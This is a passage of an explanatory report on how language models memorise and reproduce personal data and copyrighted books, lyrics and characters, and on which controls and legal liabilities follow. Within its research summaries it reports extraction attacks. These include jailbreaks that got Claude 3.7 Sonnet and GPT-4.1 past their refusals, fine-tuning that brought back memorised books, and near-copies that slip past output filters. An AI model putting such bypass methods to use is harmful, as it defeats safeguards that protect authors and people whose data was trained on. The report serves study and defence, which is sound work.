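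Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations that contained invented personal details. For an attacker who knew only a person's name, their method's top 50 guesses included the correct email address 15.85 per cent of the time and the correct date of birth 0.19 per cent of the time. Many email addresses contain the owner's name, so some of the correct addresses may have been guessed from the name rather than drawn from the training data. The method needs the probabilities the model gives each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't display.

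Staff may paste a contract into a consumer chatbot whose provider trains on conversations. If the contract appears only once in an enormous training set, these results from small models suggest that the model is unlikely to reproduce it later. The copy of the conversation on the provider's servers is probably the greater risk.

### Which controls fit, and whether bans work

Administrators can fix an exposed salary file by correcting its permissions, starting with folders open to the whole company. This can take months in an old file system. In the meantime, they can hide whole sites from Copilot with Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint feature available to every organisation with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences, but any employee who finds the files another way can still open them.

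In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, Underhill (2026) advises firms to test whether Copilot honours labels. An administrator could put a made-up word in a labelled email in each mail folder, ask Copilot about that word, and repeat the test regularly. This would have exposed the fault in Sent Items.

A firm that fine-tunes its own model can first remove personal details from the training data, since the model can learn a house style without real phone numbers. If an answer requires a customer's details, a retrieval system can fetch them using the permissions of the person asking. A fine-tuned model does not check permissions and may reveal what it has memorised to any user.

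A business account with short retention terms limits what the provider may do with pasted text, and prompt inspection can catch card numbers and other data with a fixed format. Many firms rely on written rules instead. In BlackFog's survey, 98 per cent of organisations had an AI policy, but only 56 per cent supported it with comprehensive technical controls.

Some employers ban AI tools. PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, surveyed 250 Australian office workers at large companies. *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 70 per cent had used AI at work although they believed company policy forbade it. More than half of these had received a warning or other formal sanction. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents across all four countries in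 the survey secretly used banned tools.

Bans clearly do not stop all use, but these figures don't show that bans have no effect. The figures count everyone who has broken the rule, even once, so a ban that prevented nine-tenths of the uploads could still produce the same 70 per cent. A better test would compare how much confidential text left similar firms with and without a ban. PagerDuty's survey did not measure this.

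The survey suggests that some of the forbidden use moves to personal devices, where an employer's DLP tool is unlikely to be running. Of the Australian respondents, 44 per cent had used personal devices for work involving AI, and the same share had used AI to get around the limits of approved tools. The NCSC advises organisations to reduce shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it, because they cannot block every AI service. The kitchen firm would therefore probably lose less data by giving its sales manager a business account that can summarise contracts than by blocking chatbots on the office network, because the manager could still use a phone.

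## How models come to reproduce copyrighted works

A model fine-tuned on customer letters may repeat a phone number from one of them, and a general-purpose model can likewise repeat text from a published book. If the kitchen firm asks an assistant for a brochure page about slow cooking, the answer could contain a paragraph from a cookery book that nobody at the firm has read. Researchers have measured how much of a book a model can reproduce, mostly by trying hard to extract the text.

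### From token probabilities to a copied passage

A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability that it reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of the correct next token, given the prompt and the part of the passage already produced. Fifty tokens make about 37 English words. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the probability of producing all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If each has a probability of 0.9, it falls to about 0.005. Ordinary prose usually allows several reasonable next words, so a model rarely produces a long exact match unless it has memorised the passage.

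Repeated attempts make a copy more likely, as they do with prompt injection. For example, when Meta's Llama 1 13B receives the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it has a 14.3 per cent chance of continuing the passage exactly, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). The chance of at least one exact copy in 20 attempts is therefore 1 − 0.857^20, or about 95 per cent.

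Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data and about 1.8 per cent of similar passages outside that data. Predictable wording could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent copying. For this reason, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens.

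### Repetition, model size and prompt length

According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), memorisation increases with the number of copies of a passage in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Each relationship is log-linear, so a tenfold increase in any one factor adds a roughly constant amount to the share of text a model reproduces. Repetition had a less regular effect in models trained on other data.

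Each copy of a passage in the training data can further adjust the model's parameters towards predicting it, and a larger model has more parameters in which to retain such detail. Prompting with a longer excerpt makes the model more likely to reproduce the rest, because fewer continuations are plausible. Many books contain the words "she opened the door", but a sequence of thirty words usually appears in only one.

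Models are especially likely to memorise parts of famous books, because reviews, fan sites and collections of quotations repeat them. Even if a developer leaves a novel out of the training data, the model could still memorise its best-known lines from these sources.

### Two hundred books in fourteen open-weight models

Developers release the parameters of open-weight models for download, so researchers can directly calculate the probability that a model will generate a given passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. They chose half the books at random and the rest deliberately, including popular novels and works by authors who were suing Meta.

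They took a 100-token passage starting at about every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that met each of three stricter thresholds.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
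|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, come from the same company and were both trained on Books3, so size alone does not explain the difference between them. Other training choices must matter too.

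Even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of most of the 200 books, with less than 2 per cent of the text extractable at the 0.1 per cent threshold. Only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3 were extractable from it. But the model had memorised a few books, such as George Orwell's *1984*, almost completely. Longer prompts also made more text extractable. The researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

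To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had a probability above 10^−13 per cent, so coincidence cannot realistically explain the results on older books.

The test supplies half of each passage as a prompt, so these probabilities do not show that a user could easily obtain a book. The researchers therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the first few words of the first chapter. The result was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case and add that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

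### Books from commercial models

Commercial products add refusal training and filters to the model. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether those safeguards prevent copying. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of 13 books, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak.

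The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order, then divided their total length by the length of the book. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
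| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the most successful runs, so these results do not rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced more text when the researchers restarted from later chapters. The 4 per cent it reproduced still came to about 3,200 words.

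Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost in full, two of them still under copyright in the United States. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and could not get any of them to continue it. The models were on sale in 2025 and all have newer successors, so the figures don't show how much a current model would reproduce.

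### What fine-tuning can bring back

A model that refuses to quote a book may still have memorised it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest passage that any of the three models copied exactly was over 460 words.

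Cooper (2026) argues that the paper's headline claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some books, is unsound. Cooper, a computer scientist who co-wrote both of the book studies above, published the critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, after people considering lawsuits asked about using the disputed paper as evidence.

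Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for each summary and counted every match of five or more words anywhere in the book. Cooper objects that many five-word phrases are too common to be evidence of memorisation. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording, so a model could reconstruct short phrases from the prompt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent, even though no single output contained a match of more than 20 words from the passage it was meant to reproduce.

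A version of the paper that breaks down the matches by length partly supports both sides. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6 per cent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. But after fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which are long enough to rule out coincidence. The researchers also compared books with outputs about unrelated books and found average coverage of 11.1 per cent. That check does not address Cooper's point about the prompts, because those outputs came from summaries of a different book.

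The headline percentage is therefore unreliable, but the long passages are good evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard. Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect to fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect. Firms that fine-tune a model to match their house style may therefore cause the problem without using protected books, though the researchers did not test business letters.

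### Copying in ordinary use

The kitchen firm's marketing staff would ask for a brochure rather than the text of a novel. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied such ordinary requests in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave models 3,696 writing tasks, such as letters, tutorials and travel posts, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches to their output.

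Depending on the model, between 7 and 15 per cent of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. About 2.5 per cent of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. At that rate, a firm that generated 2,000 texts a year would have about an 18 per cent chance each year of at least one 1,000-character match. The matching text might be free for anyone to reuse, such as a software licence.

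Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing. Encyclopaedia-style articles had the most, at 27 per cent.

Some overlap is normal in human writing too, so Aerni and colleagues compared the models with people who had answered the same questions online. The typical human answer contained no match of 50 characters, although a few film reviewers had plagiarised whole passages. The models matched web text almost twice as often when writing about news events from before their training ended as about later ones, which suggests that memorisation contributed. Asking for more creative wording reduced the average overlap but did not prevent occasional long copies.

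These results are from 2024 models and cannot give a current rate, but they suggest that an ordinary user is far less likely to receive a long copied passage than someone trying to extract one. An ordinary user is also less likely to notice the copying, because someone extracting a book already knows which book to compare the output with.

### Characters and images

An image can infringe copyright even if it does not match any picture in the training data. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) explains that models learn a copyrighted character more as a general concept than as a single memorised work. The training data may show the character in hundreds of poses, sizes and styles. The model learns the features these images share and can then draw the character in a pose that no artist has drawn. Copyright law protects the combination of those distinctive features.

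A model can reproduce a copyrighted character even if the user doesn't name it. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), prompts for a "well-known plumber" produced figures that clearly resemble Nintendo's Mario. The kitchen firm might ask for a cheerful rat in a chef's hat and get something very close to the hero of Pixar's *Ratatouille*. A filter that blocked the film's title would miss this prompt, because the title isn't in it.

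Resemblance alone does not establish infringement, since nobody owns the elements common to a whole genre. The same paper includes images made from a prompt for an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora. Many people would think of Indiana Jones, but some of those features may now be standard in adventure stories. Software that compares pixels cannot distinguish features specific to one character from those common to the genre.

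### Safeguards against copied text

#### Removing duplicates

Before training, a developer can search the data for repeated passages and keep one copy of each. This reduces repetition, one of the main causes of memorisation, but only where the software can match the copies. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages their models had reproduced. An exact search missed about 90 per cent of those over 150 words, while a search that ignored capitalisation and punctuation missed about 13 per cent. A tool that removes only identical passages could leave many such near-duplicates in the training data.

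#### Refusal training

Developers also train models to decline requests for long quotations from protected works. This makes copying less likely but leaves the memorised text in the parameters, so a jailbreak or fine-tuning can bring it back. Refusal training also does little to protect the brochure, because a request for a page about slow cooking contains nothing to trigger a refusal, even if the answer repeats a cookery book.

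#### Blocking matches with an index

An output filter compares the model's text with protected works as the model produces it. A simple version works as follows.

1. The provider divides the protected works into overlapping runs of, say, 50 words and stores them in an index.
2. Each time the model adds a word, the software looks up the latest 50 words in the index.
3. If it finds a match, it stops the answer or makes the model choose a different word.

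Google's Gemini has a filter for copied text. Liu and colleagues sometimes received an empty response that cited the book's title and the position of the match. Ahmed and colleagues encountered the same filter but found settings that mostly avoided it. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a similar option to withhold suggestions that match public code on GitHub.

A filter that blocks every exact copy of training text can still let near-copies through. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built such a filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). The model still produced memorised information when prompts were slightly altered to ask for a change of style, and sometimes even with the original prompts. It could change a few details and continue the passage.

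A filter that blocks 50 matching words in a row will pass a text in which every fiftieth word is different, although 98 per cent of the words are the same. Lowering the limit to ten words still allows a text that is 90 per cent identical, and it blocks a larger number of common phrases. Code filters have the same weakness, because renaming the variables in a copied program breaks up the matching text without changing how the program works.

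For the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a filter that matched only the exact text would miss more copies than it caught. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3 per cent, but Cooper and colleagues identified two others that differed only slightly from it and had a combined probability of 21.5 per cent. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, write that such near-verbatim copies would infringe, because copyright does not require an identical copy. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, so this view does not favour his former clients.

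### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a mathematical standard that needs no list of forbidden passages. The standard compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to the protected work. If the safe model produces something similar to that work, the similarity cannot come from copying.

Let p be the real model, C a protected work, and safe_C a model trained without C. In the strictest version of the standard, p is k-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every protected work C and every possible output y,

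p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The real model is therefore at most 2^k times as likely as the safe one to produce any particular text. If k = 10 and the safe model would produce the cookery writer's paragraph with probability 2^−100, the real model would produce it with probability at most 2^−90, which is still negligible.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. Software then combines the two models so that a text gets a high probability only if both give it one, and at least one of them has never seen the protected work. This protection depends on removing duplicates, because both models could memorise a paragraph that appears in both halves.

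The main objection is that a model can meet the standard and still help someone copy a work word for word. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves this and points out that the guarantee covers each prompt separately, not a series of them. If a user obtains a book in short pieces, the safe model might produce each correct piece with a probability of one in a thousand. With k = 10, the real model may be up to 1,024 times as likely to produce it, so the standard would allow it to produce every piece with certainty. Even a single prompt can defeat the guarantee if the user builds it from the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

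The standard also requires people to decide how large k may be and what the safe model must exclude. Characters make the second decision difficult. A model trained without one picture of Mario would still have been trained on thousands of others, so the comparison would permit a new picture of Mario unless the developer excluded every picture of him.

### Why data-loss prevention does not detect infringement

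The kitchen firm's DLP tool checks for the firm's own confidential data. The brochure is meant for the public, so the tool would not stop it from leaving.

The tool would need an index of other people's works to find the cookery writer's paragraph. A large AI provider may be able to build one, and Liu and colleagues infer from Gemini's filter that Google keeps copies of many books for this purpose. The kitchen firm has no such collection. It could use a plagiarism checker, but this would miss a cookery book that the checker's maker had not indexed.

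Even with a complete index, someone would have to judge what a match means. An exact copy of an oven's safety warning may be harmless, while a reworded paragraph or a newly drawn rat in a chef's hat may infringe. The firm may have a licence for the text, or the copyright may have expired. A DLP tool cannot determine these facts from the words or pixels it inspects.

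## Who is liable when generated content infringes copyright

If a kitchen firm prints an AI-generated brochure that repeats a cookery writer's paragraph, the writer could sue the firm, the company that supplied the model, or both. Nearly all court rulings on AI output so far concern suppliers, so the firm's liability depends mostly on ordinary copyright law, which applies however the firm produced the brochure.

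### What a claimant must show

In the United States, a claimant has to establish four things about an output.

1. **A protected work.** The claimant must own a valid copyright in original expression. Copyright does not cover facts, ideas or a bare list of ingredients, so the firm may use the writer's oven temperatures but not her description of a Sunday kitchen.
2. **Copying.** Two people can write similar sentences independently, and neither infringes. Direct proof of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work and the similarities between the two texts.
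3. **Substantial similarity.** The output must share enough of the work's protected expression. Elements common to a whole genre do not count.
4. **An infringing act.** The defendant must have done something that the law reserves to the owner, such as reproducing, adapting, distributing or publicly displaying the work.

Federal courts in California apply a further test to characters, which an appeals court set out in a 2015 case about Batmobile replicas. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. The Batmobile passed, and the hero of *Ratatouille* probably would too, but a generic cartoon rat would not.

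Generated text complicates proof of access to the original work. Even if nobody at a firm has opened a cookery book, a paragraph from it could have reached the firm's brochure through a model trained on the book. Copying can be indirect, so the staff's ignorance of the book seems a weak defence.

Innocent intent is no defence to direct copyright infringement in US law. In 1976, a judge held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". A firm that unknowingly prints a copied paragraph could be liable for the same reason.

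Intent affects the damages. If the owner registered the work in time, a US court can award between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work without proof of loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. Because the award is per work, printing one copied picture in 5,000 brochures leads to a single award.

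### Claims about training

Many of the best-known lawsuits concern the copies developers make to train a model, and a firm that only uses the finished product did not make those copies. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed by training a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. It rejected the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, and two California judges had found fair use for AI companies in June 2025. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It does not release claims about output, so an author who received a share could still sue over a copied passage.

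### Song lyrics and melodies in Munich

The clearest rulings on output come from two cases in the Munich Regional Court. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, brought both cases against AI companies. In the first, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics by nine German songwriters and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of those lyrics in answer to simple queries. On 11 November 2025, the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

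OpenAI argued that users were responsible, since ChatGPT produces nothing without a prompt. The court replied that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025). According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the architecture, and that the prompts were simple, so the models determined the specific content of the answers. This reasoning does not settle who would be liable if a user pasted in half a song and worked around several refusals to obtain the rest.

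The second case concerned the melodies of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno, an American company whose software generates music, accepted that its training data included recordings of the songs. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, a musical style and the title, sometimes more than 100 times. Suno argued that this elaborate prompting made GEMA the source of the copies. On 31 July 2026, the court rejected that defence because the prompts specified only the words and style, while the model supplied the melody.

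The repetition does matter for judging how often Suno infringes. If a copy appears only once in many attempts, an ordinary customer is unlikely to receive one, and the test gives a poor estimate of the infringement rate. But the output is still a copy, and the number of attempts does not change where its melody came from. Suno's defence would have been stronger if GEMA had entered the notes in its prompts.

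Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court prohibited Suno from generating infringing adaptations and from storing the songs in its models, but did not set an amount of damages. Neither Munich ruling is final. Reed Smith reports that the OpenAI case is pending before the Munich Court of Appeals and that Suno could also appeal.

Both rulings also treat the model itself as an infringing copy. In the OpenAI case, the court accepted that an exception for text and data mining covers copying to prepare training data, but not memorisation in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). If the kitchen firm downloaded an open-weight model that had memorised protected works and ran it on a server in Germany, the same reasoning might make the firm responsible for storing those copies, even if it never generated a song.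 Firms that use a provider's model over the internet do not hold a copy of it.

### Getty Images and the model as a copy

A London judge reached the opposite conclusion about models a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and its claim about infringing output after Stability blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. The judgment of 4 November 2025 therefore does not decide whether a generated picture infringed a photograph.

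Getty's main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into Britain by distributing the model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it because the model's parameters do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Suno judgment directly contradicts her conclusion. The Munich court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still holds a recognisable work after compression has discarded some of the data.

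Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had put versions of Getty's watermarks on generated pictures. The judge held Stability responsible for the marks, rather than the user who typed the prompt. The Munich court also held the model's provider responsible for output, but under copyright law.

### News summaries before the EU Court of Justice

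The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first such case, Like Company v Google, concerns a chatbot that fetches news articles and uses them in its answers, so the copying need not involve memorisation. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the case involves a Hungarian website's report that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini for a summary, and its answer included the dimensions of a special pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

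The website's owner, Like Company, relies on a separate EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications. According to the text on IE-Forum, the Hungarian court asked the EU court, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider makes the copy when a user's instruction matches or refers to an article.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), to focus on the chatbot's answers and leave aside questions about training, which he considers hypothetical in this case. His advice does not bind the court. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his test. Anyone may repeat facts, but an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point that the reader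 no longer needs the original. Getting past a paywall or another effective technical barrier to fetch the article may also infringe.

Szpunar's opinion is a partial defeat for Google, though Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents it simply as a defeat. He rejected the argument that publishers implicitly license any article they leave open to read, but according to Rijo he also found that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet his test. Gemini's errors may have helped Google, because invented details make an answer a worse substitute for the article.

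He proposes that the provider should be responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Under this approach, a provider with a good output filter would have a defence for an occasional copy, whereas in Munich it was enough that the provider had trained and designed the model. The EU court's judgment could therefore affect the pending German appeals, although it will concern the press publishers' right rather than the copyright in songs.

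### The American cases

No American court has yet issued a final ruling on whether the output of ChatGPT or Midjourney infringes copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long parts of its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts that ordinary readers would not use. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper pursue a claim that the companies had contributed to users' infringement. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

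In October 2025, the same judge refused to dismiss authors' claims about ChatGPT's summaries. He thought a jury could find its summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel, because it included plot, characters and other protected elements. The ruling only allows the claim to proceed, but it means firms cannot assume that rewording a source avoids infringement. Szpunar reaches much the same view about paraphrased news.

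Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. Warner Bros. sued in September, alleging that a prompt for a "classic comic book superhero battle" had produced Warner's heroes without naming any of them. The court has combined the suits but has not ruled on infringement. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026 under which Midjourney must copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. The data could help the studios prove that Midjourney had access to their works.

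*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney has in turn demanded details of the studios' own use of AI. A judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but found the broader requests irrelevant or legally privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Even daily use of image generators by Disney would not give Midjourney a licence to its characters, though it might be relevant to fair use.

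Part of the Midjourney case depends on secondary liability, under which one party is liable for another's infringement. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited this liability for internet service providers in a ruling that Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists among the year's most important. Midjourney then sought to narrow the suit against it. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios responded that companies remain liable for intentionally promoting infringement. The ruling may also weaken the contributory claim in the New York Times case, to the extent that the claim rests on what OpenAI knew about its users. It does not affect claims that a provider itself makes or displays the copies.

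In November 2022, anonymous programmers complained in Doe v GitHub that GitHub Copilot reproduced open-source code without its authors' names and licence terms. They sued under the licences and a US statute that forbids removing copyright information from a work, rather than for copyright infringement. In 2024, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim under the statute because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed to consider whether the statute requires identical copies. Copyright infringement does not require them, so the dismissal does little to protect a firm that publishes near-copies.

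### How liability divides between provider, firm and user

**The model provider** is the usual defendant, because it chose the training data, controls the safeguards and can pay large damages. The Munich court held providers directly responsible for copies that simple prompts produced. American law is less settled. Courts there generally require "volitional conduct", meaning that a direct infringer must itself have caused the copy. A provider can argue that the user caused it by typing the prompt. That argument is more persuasive when the user named the character than when a request for a superhero battle returned Superman.

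**The deploying firm** acts separately from the provider when it prints or posts the output. The kitchen firm chooses the picture, reproduces it in 5,000 brochures and distributes them. The law reserves reproduction and distribution to the copyright owner, so a ruling that the provider was responsible for generating the picture would not excuse the printing. A firm that puts a chatbot or image generator on its own website faces another risk, because it delivers output to the public that none of its staff have seen.

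**The individual user** can also infringe directly. In the United States, an employer is liable for infringement that employees commit in the course of their work. The employee remains liable, but a claimant would normally pursue the employer, which has more money. A freelance designer or someone who sells generated posters has no employer to share the cost.

No well-known ruling in the United States, Britain or the EU has held a firm liable for copyright infringement merely because it published output from another company's model. The closest precedent is probably a Chinese case. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of a website called Tab liable for pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, that the site generated using another company's model. The court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, but refused to order the removal of Ultraman from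 the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. The case differs from one about publishing alone, because Tab generated the pictures for its customers.

Publishing generated content can be risky despite the lack of rulings. A copyright owner who finds a copied picture in a brochure can rely on the ordinary law of reproduction, without needing a court to decide anything about AI. Such disputes often end without a judgment, after the owner sends a letter and the publisher pays and withdraws the brochure.

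A German ruling outside copyright suggests the same conclusion. In June 2026, a court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output* quotes the finding that Google had adopted the claims in the summaries "as its own". The kitchen firm would find it even harder to disown a brochure published under its name.

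### What the providers' indemnities cover

Large providers offer business customers an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. The indemnity determines whether the firm can pass the bill on to the provider, but it does not change who is liable to the cookery writer, who can still sue the firm.

The table compares the promises that the four companies made in their business terms published between 2023 and 2025. Providers revise these terms, so the version in a firm's own contract is the one that applies.

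| | Who is covered | Required safeguards | Deliberate or knowing infringement | Altered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Business customers of paid products on its list, including Microsoft 365 Copilot | Leave filters on. Customers who build their own applications must also apply the protections in Microsoft's documentation | Excluded if the customer knew or should have known that its use was likely to infringe | Covered, unless the customer should have known that the change was likely to infringe |
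| OpenAI | API and ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Use the filters, citations and safety features provided | Excluded if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe | Excluded |
| Google | Customers of listed Google Cloud and Workspace services | Do not disable or ignore filters, citations or instructions | Excluded on much the same basis | Excluded, since the promise covers only unmodified output |
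| Anthropic | Paying customers on its commercial terms | No separate filter condition in the indemnity, but use must comply with the terms | Excluded if the customer knew or should have known that its use infringed | Excluded if the claim arises from the change |

Microsoft sets the most detailed conditions for customers who build their own applications. They must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test the application for protected material and keep a report of the tests to show Microsoft if someone sues. A small firm that puts a recipe chatbot on its website could easily fail to keep that report.

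All four also exclude trade mark claims that arise from using output in trade. This barely affects a firm that uses a model to summarise reports, but it matters a great deal for marketing, because a film studio may own both the copyright in a character and trade marks in its name and appearance.

Personal accounts generally have no such protection. OpenAI's consumer terms require a business that uses a personal account to indemnify OpenAI. If an employee makes a company brochure in a personal account, the company could therefore be unprotected and also have to cover OpenAI's losses.

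### A rat in a chef's hat, under OpenAI's terms

Suppose the firm's marketing manager asks ChatGPT for a cheerful rat in a chef's hat beside an oven. The rat in the picture has the same blue-grey fur, large ears and pink nose as the hero of *Ratatouille*. The firm prints the picture, and Disney, which owns Pixar, demands payment. Whether OpenAI pays depends on the answers to the following questions.

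1. **Which account did the manager use?** The firm's ChatGPT Enterprise account is covered. The manager's personal account is not, even if the firm refunds the subscription.
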